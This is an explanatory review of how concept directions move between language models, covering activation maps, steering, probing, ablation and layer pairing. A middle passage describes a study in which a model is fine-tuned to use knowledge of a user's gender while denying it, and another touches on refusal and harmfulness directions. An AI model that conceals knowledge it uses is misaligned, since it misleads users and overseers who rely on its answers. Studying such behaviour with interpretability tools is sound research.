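# Concept transfer between neural models, and where safety-relevant knowledge resides after fine-tuning

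## What it means for a model to hold a concept

Concept transfer means taking something one neural network has learned and making it work in another. The networks are mostly large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. In doing so, they become sensitive to properties nobody labelled for them, such as the language of a sentence, the mood of a review, or the danger in a request. To transfer a concept, researchers can fit a mathematical map between the internal states of two models, copy a change in one model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) into the other, or train the second model on text the first has produced.

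The subject raises two questions: what moves between models, and what remains after fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. On the first, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* whether one model's representation of a concept can steer another model with different training data. On the second, a model trained to stop refusing dangerous requests may or may not still distinguish them from harmless ones. The questions are connected because whether a concept transfers is evidence about where in the network it is located.

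### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes for a given token at a given layer.

Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at its own position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal computations of neural networks, give the update as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

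h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the activation within that layer after attention has added its output but before the MLP has. Each step adds to the vector, so the activation after layer 20 is the starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next.

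Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and nothing in the computation singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream. A concept may lie along any direction in that space, not only along a coordinate axis, so most of the research looks for directions.

### A concept as a direction

A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which a concept varies. The simplest way to find one, called difference in means, is to subtract the average activation on texts that lack the concept from the average activation on texts that have it.

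Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the concept were cheerfulness. Two cheerful texts have activations (5, 2) and (3, 4), with a mean of (4, 3). Two gloomy texts have activations (1, 3) and (1, 1), with a mean of (1, 2). The difference in means is (3, 1). A text's score along this direction is 3 times the first number in its activation plus 1 times the second, so the first cheerful text scores 3×5 + 1×2 = 17.

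| Text | Activation | Score along (3, 1) | Activation after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful A | (5, 2) | 17 | (−0.1, 0.3) |
| Cheerful B | (3, 4) | 13 | (−0.9, 2.7) |
| Gloomy C | (1, 3) | 6 | (−0.8, 2.4) |
| Gloomy D | (1, 1) | 4 | (−0.2, 0.6) |

(The last column is discussed below.) Any cut-off between 6 and 13 on the score sorts all four texts correctly. In an example this small, the first number alone would be enough. The second alone would not, because it is larger for gloomy C than for cheerful A. The direction gives the second number only a third of the weight.

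Real cases differ mainly in size. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Huang and colleagues describe a variant that uses matched pairs, such as a question about whether a remark is happy, followed by "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. One can average the differences within the pairs or take the main axis along which they vary.

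Labelled examples limit the search to concepts that a researcher has thought of in advance, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many dictionary entries at once. Researchers usually work out what an entry represents by reading the texts that activate it most. One entry found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation made the model more likely to write about the bridge.

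*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong claim, that every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, that some are. The strong claim has clear counterexamples. Days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in several other models. The weak claim is easier to defend but less useful, because a result for one concept, layer and model does not carry over to others. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, for instance, researchers found a direction linking countries to their capitals, which the training text mentions often, but none linking companies to their chief executives, which it mentions rarely. Researchers therefore need to check whether a given safety concept has a usable direction in the layer and model they are studying.

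### What probing, steering and ablation can establish

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. In the toy example, "call it cheerful if the score is above 10" is a probe. A real probe learns its weights and cut-off from labelled activations, and the researcher tests it on texts not used in training.

High probe accuracy shows that a model's representations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews objections to probing, including concerns about its reliance on correlation and the choice of classifier and baseline. A flexible enough classifier can fit almost anything, so its accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. The usual safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and measure how much better it does on the real ones.

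Low probe accuracy proves even less about whether a model holds a concept than high accuracy does. A model trained on records of Othello games represents the board linearly, yet linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Linear probes trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99%. The earlier result had looked like evidence against a linear representation, but those probes were trained on the wrong concept.

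In steering, the researcher goes beyond reading activations and adds a concept direction, now called a steering vector, to them while the model is writing. Adding (3, 1) to gloomy D gives (4, 2), which scores 14, on the cheerful side of the cut-off. If the model's text also turns cheerful, the direction can influence behaviour. The researcher also picks a multiplier for the vector, often by hand; Huang and colleagues note that a small one has little effect and a very large one produces nonsense. Barez and colleagues point out that the added vector may shift several features at once, or cause the behaviour through a pathway that has little to do with the model's normal mechanism. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence about what the model does when it isn't steered.

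Ablation removes something to find out what depends on it. For a direction r, the operation subtracts from each activation x its component along r:

x′ = x − (x·r / r·r) r

In the last column of the table, all four texts score zero along (3, 1), and the cheerful and gloomy averages coincide. But the cheerful texts are now at the two ends of the remaining line, with the gloomy ones between them, so a rule that picks out the extremes would still sort them perfectly. Removing a direction therefore doesn't always remove the information. If a model loses a behaviour after an ablation, it depended on what the researcher removed, which may include more than the concept. If the behaviour survives, the model may not have been using the concept, or may have had another copy of it.

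In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared probing with causal interventions on a task with a known answer. They trained tiny two-layer models to complete sequences of nested brackets. A probe could estimate from the residual stream how many brackets were open at each point, and on the harder versions of the task its estimates had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true count. Ablating the directions behind those estimates did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one.

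In Sharma and colleagues' follow-up interventions, the directions that encode nesting depth seem to help determine where attention goes, even though deleting them from the residual stream does no harm. The deletion result alone therefore doesn't show that the models compute depth without using it. An intervention can show that a concept is unused only in the way that the intervention tests.

Relying only on probes can lead a researcher to look for a mechanism in the wrong layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) covers image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not change the answer. The same swap did change the answer in the middle layers, where probes found little trace of the count.

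### How training builds a model up

Developers first pretrain a chat model on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has most of the finished system's factual knowledge. Safety training then produces an aligned model, which helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Anyone with access to the weights can fine-tune it again for a trade, a style or a harmful purpose. Much of this later training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and learns a small correction to each, called an adapter. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million. This fine-tuning takes little compute, and because the adapters are separate from the original weights, one can inspect them, remove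 them or try them on another model.

A model's "knowledge of danger" loosely refers to several things that training can change independently. A model recognises harm if its internal state differs between harmful and harmless requests, while its disposition to refuse is a tendency in its output. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found an activation direction for each in three open chat models. To test whether the directions were distinct, they gave the model a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked whether the request could cause harm. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. If both directions represented the same concept, the answers should have matched. When the model is given the request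 without the question about harm, either push can produce a refusal.

Dangerous knowledge, meaning facts and methods that would help someone do damage, comes largely from pretraining text. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text and showed that filtering could remove knowledge that served as a proxy for biohazardous capability. Later training can also plant a particular fact that the model then conceals. A refusal alone is weak evidence of whether a model holds such knowledge, because a model can also refuse to explain something it could not have explained.

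### Present, accessible and used

People arguing about whether a model "still has" a concept often conflate three claims that need different evidence. A concept is present if some procedure can recover it from the model, accessible if the model expresses it under ordinary prompting, and used if it causally affects the model's behaviour.

Models often contain information that they don't use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes in its review of probing research that the residual stream carries information that doesn't show in the next-token predictions. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a model's final layer picked out the right answer in 74% of trials where the model had just produced the wrong one, 37 times the rate of chance. The opening-bracket counts were also present in Sharma and colleagues' models, though the models apparently didn't need them.

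*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a purpose-built model that separates all three. The model is Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model from Google, fine-tuned with LoRA on 500 first-person questions with answers that always suited a user of one gender. The training text never stated the gender, and further examples taught the model to deny knowing it.

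The fine-tuned model's knowledge of the user's gender is in use. On questions with two possible answers, where the right one depends only on the user's gender, the model did about as well as the original did with the gender stated in its prompt. Without that hint, the original scored near chance. This evidence is from behaviour, not ablation, but it is hard to see how else the model could get the answers right. When asked directly, the model typically replies that it has no information about the user's gender, so the knowledge is not accessible. It is still present, since a sparse autoencoder can pick up features related to women in a model trained on female users even as that model denies knowing the gender. When Cywiński and colleagues gave such internal readings to a smaller model, it guessed the gender more accurately.

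The separation is less clear than the definitions suggest. When the model was asked directly, the internal trace appeared in only a fraction of runs, probably because a model can refuse to give a fact without first retrieving it. An earlier version of the experiment, which did not mix unrelated conversations into the training data, left traces that were unrealistically easy to find. Some unusual prompting methods recovered the gender more than 90% of the time without examining the model's internals. Whether knowledge counts as accessible therefore depends on which prompting methods count as ordinary.

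## Fitting a map between two models' activations

A concept direction found in one model can't be used directly in another, because nothing in training ties the tenth coordinate of one model's residual stream to the tenth coordinate of another's. The number of coordinates may also differ; an activation has 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. Researchers therefore fit an activation map, a function that converts the source model's activations into the target's, and use it to transfer the direction. They run both models on the same text, choose which source layer to pair with which target layer, fit the function, and check it on held-out text.

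### Collecting matched activations

Each training example for the map is a pair of activations, one from each model, for the same piece of text. Pairing activations is simplest when both models have the same tokenizer, because they then split the text into the same tokens. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used pairs of models from the same family (Pythia, GPT-2 or Gemma 2). They stored the activations at every ordinary token in 180,000 samples of web text and tested the map on the next 1,000.

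Models from different families usually split text into tokens differently, so the twelfth token in one may have no counterpart in the other. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) used only the activation at each prompt's final token. Every prompt has a final token under any tokenizer, and only its activation can depend on the whole prompt. But each prompt then provides one example instead of hundreds.

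The choice of text matters because a map may fail on tokens unlike those it was fitted to. Chen and colleagues left out special tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a chat. They suspect this is why their method did poorly at moving instruction-following vectors between two chat models, whose prompts contain those markers. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted maps between base models on ten million tokens of The Pile, a public text collection, and mixed in chat logs for chat models.

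### Least squares, rotations and paired maps

Most of these maps are affine, meaning that they multiply the source activation by a matrix A and add a fixed vector p, the bias:

h_T ≈ A h_S + p

Least squares picks the A and p that minimise the total squared error over all the training pairs:

min over A, p of Σ ‖A h_S + p − h_T‖²

There is a formula for the answer. Subtract the mean from each set of activations and stack what remains as the rows of two matrices, H_S and H_T. Then

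Aᵀ = (H_Sᵀ H_S)⁻¹ H_Sᵀ H_T  and  p = (target mean) − A (source mean)

The bias only lines up the two averages. Everything the map does to differences between activations is in A.

For example, suppose both models have two coordinates, and a source activation (x, y) always corresponds to (2y + 5, x + 5) in the target. Least squares would recover A = [[0, 2], [1, 0]] and p = (5, 5). The matrix swaps the coordinates and doubles y, and p adds 5 to each, so the source activations (1, 0) and (3, 1) become (5, 6) and (7, 8).

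The inverse in the formula exists only if there are at least as many independent examples as source coordinates. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) transfers a safety direction from a general chat model to models specialised in code, mathematics or medicine, and fits the map on 100 prompts. The source model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 4,096 coordinates, so each row of A has 4,096 unknowns and only 100 equations, and many different matrices fit the training pairs perfectly. Standard solvers return the matrix with the smallest norm, which maps any part of a direction outside the span of the 100 training activations to zero. With so few examples, a perfect training fit is not evidence that the map is good, and its quality can only be judged on held-out text.

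Orthogonal Procrustes is a stricter method. It minimises the same error but allows only rotations and reflections:

min over A of ‖H_S Aᵀ − H_T‖²  subject to  AᵀA = I

The singular value decomposition H_Tᵀ H_S = U Σ Vᵀ gives the solution, A = U Vᵀ. This map preserves all lengths and angles, so in the example it could reproduce the swap but not the doubling. If a Procrustes map fits well, the two models arrange their activations in nearly the same shape, which is a stronger result than a good least-squares fit. This form also requires both models to have the same number of coordinates. Gan and colleagues call their map a Procrustes alignment, but their formula doesn't require the map to preserve lengths and angles, so it is ordinary least squares.

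Chen and colleagues fit two affine maps at once, one up from the smaller model to the larger and one down:

T↑(h) = A↑ h + p↑  and  T↓(h) = A↓ h + p↓

They train both by gradient descent to minimise the sum of four errors, each a mean squared error over the coordinates:

L = ‖T↑(h_small) − h_large‖² + ‖T↓(h_large) − h_small‖² + α ‖T↓(T↑(h_small)) − h_small‖² + α ‖T↑(T↓(h_large)) − h_large‖²

The terms multiplied by α are an inversion penalty. They are small when mapping an activation up and back down, or down and back up, nearly recovers the original. The researchers chose α = 1 after trying several values, and found that the penalty made the maps more faithful. The penalty also suits one of their uses for the maps, running the small model's sparse autoencoder on the large model. They map an activation down, reconstruct it with the autoencoder, and map the result back up.

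One could instead train the maps directly on how well the joined models predict text, but that would require computing gradients through the later layers of both models. Matching activations takes much less compute. For the Pythia pair, Chen and colleagues put the compute for fitting the maps at about a sixtieth of that for training one sparse autoencoder on the smaller model, with the activations already stored. But squared error depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so a map can have a low error and still lose a concept that accounts for little of the variation.

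### Moving a direction needs only the matrix

A concept direction is a difference between activations, usually between two averages, and the bias cancels out of any difference:

(A h₁ + p) − (A h₂ + p) = A (h₁ − h₂)

In the example, the source activations (1, 0) and (3, 1) differ by (2, 1). Their images (5, 6) and (7, 8) differ by (2, 2), which is A times (2, 1). Applying the map with its bias to (2, 1) would give (7, 7).

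Here (7, 7) points the same way as (2, 2), so rescaling the vector would fix the mistake, but usually the two directions would differ. The opposite direction, (−2, −1), should map to (−2, −2), but adding the bias gives (3, 3), so a concept and its opposite would push the target model the same way. Bello and colleagues nevertheless include the bias p, writing the mapped steering vector as Av + p. Chen and colleagues and Gan and colleagues correctly use the matrix alone. The longer p is relative to Av, the more the error matters.

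Moving a vector between models can also change its length. The direction (2, 1) has length 2.24 and its image (2, 2) has length 2.83, so a multiplier that worked in the source model may be too strong or too weak in the target. Chen and colleagues rescale the moved vector to length one, then remeasure how far typical examples of the concept lie along it in the target model.

Probes are a case where the bias does count. To use a small model's probe, with weights w, on a large model, Chen and colleagues map the large model's activation down and score the result:

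w·(A↓ h + p↓) = (A↓ᵀ w)·h + w·p↓

The probe's direction in the large model is A↓ᵀ w, so it depends on the downward map, whereas a steering vector moved into the same model uses the upward map. The last term adds the same constant to every score, so omitting it would not change the order of the texts but would put the cut-off in the wrong place.

All of this depends on the map being affine. With a curved map, a direction maps to different vectors at different starting points, so no single vector in the target model corresponds to it. Sudakov and colleagues' map has a nonlinear part, so they map the receiving model's activation into the model that has the steering vector, add the vector there, and map the resulting change back.

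### Choosing which layers to pair

The most common rule pairs layers at the same relative depth. If the source model has L_S layers and the target model has L_T, it pairs source layer ℓ with target layer ℓ × L_T / L_S, rounded down. This rule needs no data, but it assumes that both models perform the same computations at the same relative depth.

Chen and colleagues pick a layer in the smaller model and use singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) to find the layer in the larger model that best matches it. SVCCA first reduces each layer's activations to their main directions of variation, which removes much of the noise. It then finds pairs of directions, one in each model, whose values rise and fall together across the same tokens, and averages their correlations. The best match is the layer with the highest average. SVCCA suits this purpose because it measures how close the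 relation between two layers is to linear and needs only a small sample of tokens.

| Models | Layer in the smaller model | Match by relative depth | Match by SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3 of 6 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 6 of 12 | 12 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 20 of 26 | 32 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The two rules give nearly the same layer for Gemma. For the smaller pairs, SVCCA gives an earlier layer than the other rule does. The difference for Pythia is a sixth of the network's depth.

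Both rules give each layer a single partner. MATCHA, the method of Sudakov and colleagues, learns the pairing along with the map and lets each target layer draw on several source layers. For a given prompt it starts from the final-token activations x_1, x_2 and so on at all the source layers. Each target layer ℓ has a learned vector q_ℓ, and the method computes a vector k_j of the same size, d, from the activation at each source layer j. The weight of source layer j in rebuilding target layer ℓ is

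α(ℓ, j) = softmax over j of (q_ℓ · k_j / √d)

where softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The rest of the map takes the weighted average of the source activations, multiplies it by a matrix W that all the layers share, and adds the output of a small nonlinear network:

z_ℓ = W Σ_j α(ℓ, j) x_j  and  ĥ_ℓ = z_ℓ + FF(z_ℓ)

The weights form a table with a row for each target layer and a column for each source layer, so researchers can see how the layers are paired. The table changes from prompt to prompt because the k vectors come from the activations.

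Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They used LIMA, a set of 1,030 training conversations and 300 test prompts. The main test is retrieval. Recall@1 is the share of cases in which the true target activation is nearest to the mapped activation, and Precision@1 is the share in which the mapped activation is nearest to the true one. Guessing among 300 prompts would succeed about 0.3% of the time.

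| Method (Recall@1 / Precision@1) | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-V: relative depth, separate linear map for each layer | 0.541 / 0.395 | 0.617 / 0.517 | 0.627 / 0.465 |
| Fixed weights from layer similarity, MATCHA's feature map | 0.544 / 0.457 | 0.634 / 0.561 | 0.567 / 0.464 |
| Relative depth, MATCHA's feature map | 0.727 / 0.917 | 0.757 / 0.918 | 0.686 / 0.856 |
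| MATCHA | 0.833 / 0.968 | 0.847 / 0.958 | 0.808 / 0.962 |

MATCHA scores highest in every column, with the largest gains between families and from smaller models to larger ones. The learned pairing accounts for only part of its lead over Command-V, an earlier method. For transfer from smaller to larger models, replacing Command-V's separate linear maps with MATCHA's feature map, at the same relative depths, raises Precision@1 from 0.465 to 0.856. Learning the pairing adds another 0.106. A likely reason the feature map helps is that its shared matrix learns from every layer at once, while each of Command-V's separate maps has about a thousand examples for a matrix with thousands of columns.

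Mixing several layers doesn't help by itself either. The method in the second row of the table also blends source layers, with fixed weights based on how similarly two layers arrange the same prompts, and it does worse than pairing each layer with one partner. In MATCHA's own tables, each target layer draws on a band of source layers at roughly its own relative depth, and restricting it to the single best source layer lowers the scores considerably. Versions that use the same weights for every prompt also do worse. Pairs that include Gemma have less regular tables and lower scores.

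Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, and a blend may simply estimate it better, so the band does not show that a concept is spread over several layers. High retrieval scores are also possible with large errors, since a mapped activation can be closer to the right prompt than to 299 others and still be some way from it. MATCHA scores between 0.413 and 0.433 on a harder measure, the overlap between a prompt's five nearest neighbours in the two models. Two lists of five that share three prompts would score 0.429.

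### Maps from the vocabulary, and comparisons without a map

Models with the same tokenizer share a vocabulary, so some methods match them token by token and need neither matched text nor paired layers. Each token has an unembedding, which is its vector in the final matrix that turns an activation into token scores. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) use 100,000 tokens to fit a least-squares matrix, without a bias, from the source model's unembeddings to the target's. Their method, Emb2Emb, then applies this matrix to steering vectors from the middle layers.

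A matrix fitted on output vectors could plausibly work on directions from the middle of a network, though this is not obvious. At the last layer, adding a token's unembedding to the activation raises that token's score. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector added earlier can still affect the final activation. Steering vectors also tend to lie near the unembeddings of related words. After a vector for short-sighted choices was moved from Llama 3 8B to the 3B model, the tokens nearest to it included "simpler" and "immediate".

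The method requires the two models' token vectors to be arranged similarly, which can be checked beforehand. The check computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for all pairs among 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlates the results between models. Most pairs of models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families matched closely, but the Gemma 2 models matched less well. The larger Llama 3 models have separate vectors for reading a token and for predicting it. Only the predicting vectors matched, so the reading vectors would have provided little shared structure for fitting a map.

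An earlier method moves a matrix instead of a vector. LM-Steer, which Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, changes a model's style by replacing each token's output vector e with e + εWe, where W is a learned matrix and ε sets the strength. If c is the model's final activation, the token's score c·e changes by ε cᵀWe. To move W to another model, the researchers fit a matrix H that turns the target's token vectors e′ into the source's, so that e ≈ He′, and assume that it does the same for the final activations, so that c ≈ Hc′. Then

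cᵀ W e ≈ (Hc′)ᵀ W (He′) = c′ᵀ (Hᵀ W H) e′

and the target model can use HᵀWH in place of W. The assumption about c is a strong one, because H comes from the token vectors alone. If both models are also to give each token the same score, so that c·e = c′·e′, then H must preserve lengths and angles, as a Procrustes map does and an ordinary least-squares map need not. In practice the moved matrix keeps part of its effect.

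Relative representations avoid fitting a matrix altogether. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a set of anchors, which are inputs that both models process. They then describe each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations of the anchors:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), cos(h(x), h(a₂)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_k)))

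If one model's activations are a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other's, the angles between activations are the same in both models, and so are the lists r(x). A later network trained on one model's lists can then use the other's without further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes such exchanges between models trained from different random starts, with different architectures and on different languages. The method still requires anchors known to correspond between the models, such as translations of the same sentence.

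More general maps do not preserve cosines. In the two-coordinate example, the source activations (1, 0) and (3, 1) have a cosine of 0.95. Their images (5, 6) and (7, 8) have a cosine above 0.999, because the shift by (5, 5) moves both far from the origin in the same direction. Without the shift, the cosine is 0.83, because the map doubles one coordinate. An affine map would fit this pair of models perfectly, but their relative representations would disagree. The 2022 paper lists the choice of anchors and of similarity function as open questions, and *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) addresses both. Relative representations also cannot be used directly for steering, because a list of similarities cannot be added to the target's residual stream.

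### How well the joined models predict text

To test a map by stitching, a researcher runs the first layers of one model, maps the resulting activation into the other model's space, and runs that model's remaining layers to get a prediction. Chen and colleagues report the usual next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Start small, finish large | Start large, finish small | Large, mapped down and back up |
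|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues interpret these losses as close to those of the original models and limited by the weaker model of each pair. That describes GPT-2 well, where starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one gives a loss of 3.08, almost exactly the small model's own. In Gemma, however, starting in the 2B model and finishing in the 9B gives 3.28, which is worse than either model alone (2.52 for the 2B and 2.36 for the 9B). A loss of 2.36 is equivalent to an even choice among about 11 tokens, and a loss of 3.28 to one among about 27. The map clearly preserves a lot of information, since a random map would leave the later layers with nothing they could use, but it also loses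 a lot.

Some loss is unavoidable when the source is narrower than the target. The upward matrix for Gemma has 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns, so its rank, the number of independent directions it can produce, is at most 2,304. The mapped activations therefore miss at least 1,280 of the 9B's dimensions, however much data is used to fit the matrix. In the same way, a linear map from one coordinate to two can reach only the points on a line. The downward matrix maps at least 1,280 independent directions in the 9B to zero, so a concept that lies along one of them is lost.

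The last column of the table shows how much of the rise in Gemma's loss the rank limit can explain. Mapping the 9B's own activations down to 2,304 coordinates and back up confines them to the same slice, and raises the loss only from 2.36 to 2.66. This confinement therefore adds about 0.30 to the loss, while starting from the 2B's activations adds 0.92. Most of that 0.92 must come from information that the 2B lacks at that layer, or holds in a form that an affine map cannot translate. The 2B's activations return almost intact when mapped up and back down, with a loss of 2.53. That shows little about how well the models agree, because the inversion penalty trains the maps to reverse each other.

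### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

Bello and colleagues propose a reason why such a simple map should work. They hypothesize that for two models with the same tokenizer and training data, there is an affine map and a pair of layers such that the mapped source activation approximately equals the target's on any text of the kind the models were trained on. They deliberately leave open how close the approximation has to be.

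The argument assumes that the training data determine a universal set of features, each a direction in a space with more dimensions than either model has. A text x activates a few of these features with strengths c(x). Write u(x) for the sum of the active features in the universal space, each multiplied by its strength. Each model then holds its own linear compression of this sum:

h_S = P_Sᵀ u(x) + b_S  and  h_T = P_Tᵀ u(x) + b_T

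To get from one to the other, one undoes the source's compression and applies the target's. With ⁺ for the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has, this gives

A = P_Tᵀ (P_Sᵀ)⁺  and  p = b_T − A b_S

The derivation assumes that features are directions. This is close to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which has known counterexamples. The derivation also assumes that both models activate the same features with the same strengths at the chosen layers, which is why Bello and colleagues pair layers at similar relative depths. The pseudoinverse cannot restore what the source's compression discarded. For example, if the universal space had three coordinates, and the source kept the first two while the target kept the last two, no map could recover the third from the source's activations. The equation holds exactly only when the target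 uses nothing that the source has dropped, which is unlikely when the target is the larger model.

Bello and colleagues also test the hypothesis directly, but chance would give nearly the same result. They took the dictionaries of two sparse autoencoders, one trained on Gemma 2 2B and one on the 9B, each with 16,384 entries, and used least squares to predict the 2B's dictionary from the 9B's. The error had a total size of about 114, far below the error for random matrices, and they call this strong evidence. Dictionary entries of this kind normally have length one, so the total size of the 2B's dictionary is √16,384, or 128. Regression on 3,584 unrelated columns would remove about 22% of the squared total and leave an error of about 113. The random matrices may have given a larger error only because they contained larger numbers. The comparison also treats entry 500 in one dictionary as the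 same feature as entry 500 in the other, although separately trained dictionaries have no common order. Their steering experiments support the hypothesis better, because vectors mapped from the 2B changed the 9B's behaviour much as its own vectors did.

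## Which concepts transfer, and between which models

A map can preserve most of what a model needs to predict text but still lose a particular concept, so researchers also test concepts one at a time. They move a steering vector or probe into the target model, then compare the result with the unmodified target and with a vector or probe made from the target itself. Without the second comparison, they couldn't tell whether a weak result meant that the map failed or that the concept is hard to steer in that model.

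### The language of a reply

Chen and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B answer English prompts in 20 other European languages. For each language they took the difference in means between text in that language and English text from the European Parliament's proceedings, and moved the resulting vector v to the other model with an affine map. They then steered by setting each activation's score along v to a fixed value:

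h′ = h + (z − h·v) v

Here v has length one, and z is the average score of text in the chosen language. If an activation scores 2 and French text averages 9, the method adds 7v. The 163 test prompts did not specify a reply language, and without steering, at most about 1% of replies were in the chosen language. The table gives the percentage with steering.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
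|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Italian | 69 | 60 | 7 | 56 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

German and Spanish transfer almost completely in both directions, while Czech hardly transfers at all. Greek is the most informative failure because the fault lies in the map between the models. Each model's own Greek vector works at least 85% of the time, so both models have a usable direction at the chosen layers, but the vector mapped from the 2B makes the 9B reply in Greek only 4% of the time.

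A likely reason is that the map was fitted on too little Greek text. Chen and colleagues fitted it on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages, and found that transfer worked better for languages that appear more often in that collection. Errors on a rare language add little to the total error that least squares minimizes. Refitting the map on text with more Greek and Czech would test this explanation.

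Some of the 9B's results with its own vectors look faulty. In French and Italian, these vectors do far worse than vectors from the 2B, though they should work at least as well. When the languages are sorted by two-letter code, the nine from French to Romanian all score 9% or less with the 9B's own vectors, and the other eleven all score 17% or more. An unbroken alphabetical run suggests a problem with a batch of experiments rather than a difference between the languages. On the other eleven languages, the 9B's own vectors average 54%, the same as the 2B's across all 20, and the transferred vectors average 18%. The overall averages of 32% and 22% therefore make transfer into the 9B look better than it probably is.

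The same problem affects Chen and colleagues' summary measure, which is the transferred vector's success rate divided by the success rate of the target model's own vector, capped at one. Romanian in the 9B model counts as a perfect transfer because the transferred vector produced one Romanian reply in 163 and the model's own vector produced none.

Transfer also saves little work in this experiment, because remeasuring z in the target model requires text in the chosen language, and that text is enough to compute a vector there directly.

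### Formatting, topics and personality traits

Chen and colleagues transferred vectors for instructions about the form of a reply between the chat versions of the two Gemma models. These instructions transferred less well than languages did. Instructions about upper and lower case transferred best from the 9B to the 2B. From the 2B to the 9B, the transferred vectors mostly had little effect, even for instructions that the 9B's own vectors could reliably make it follow. No transferred vector did better than the target model's own. Some instructions had only about ten pairs of examples, so noisy vectors may explain part of the weak transfer.

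Bello and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B towards three easily recognised behaviours: writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French. They compared two maps from the 2B model to the 9B. One took the 2B's activations as input, and the other took the strengths that a sparse autoencoder assigns to its dictionary entries for those activations. Steering with the second map was more effective. They expected this because their theory treats the strengths as closer to the features that all models share, and recovering them from an activation loses information.

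Size could also explain the difference. The second map has 16,384 inputs to the first's 2,304, so it has about seven times as many weights to fit. It is also not subject to the rank limit on maps from the 2B's activations. Comparing the second map with an equally large one from another expansion of the 2B's activations would distinguish between the two explanations.

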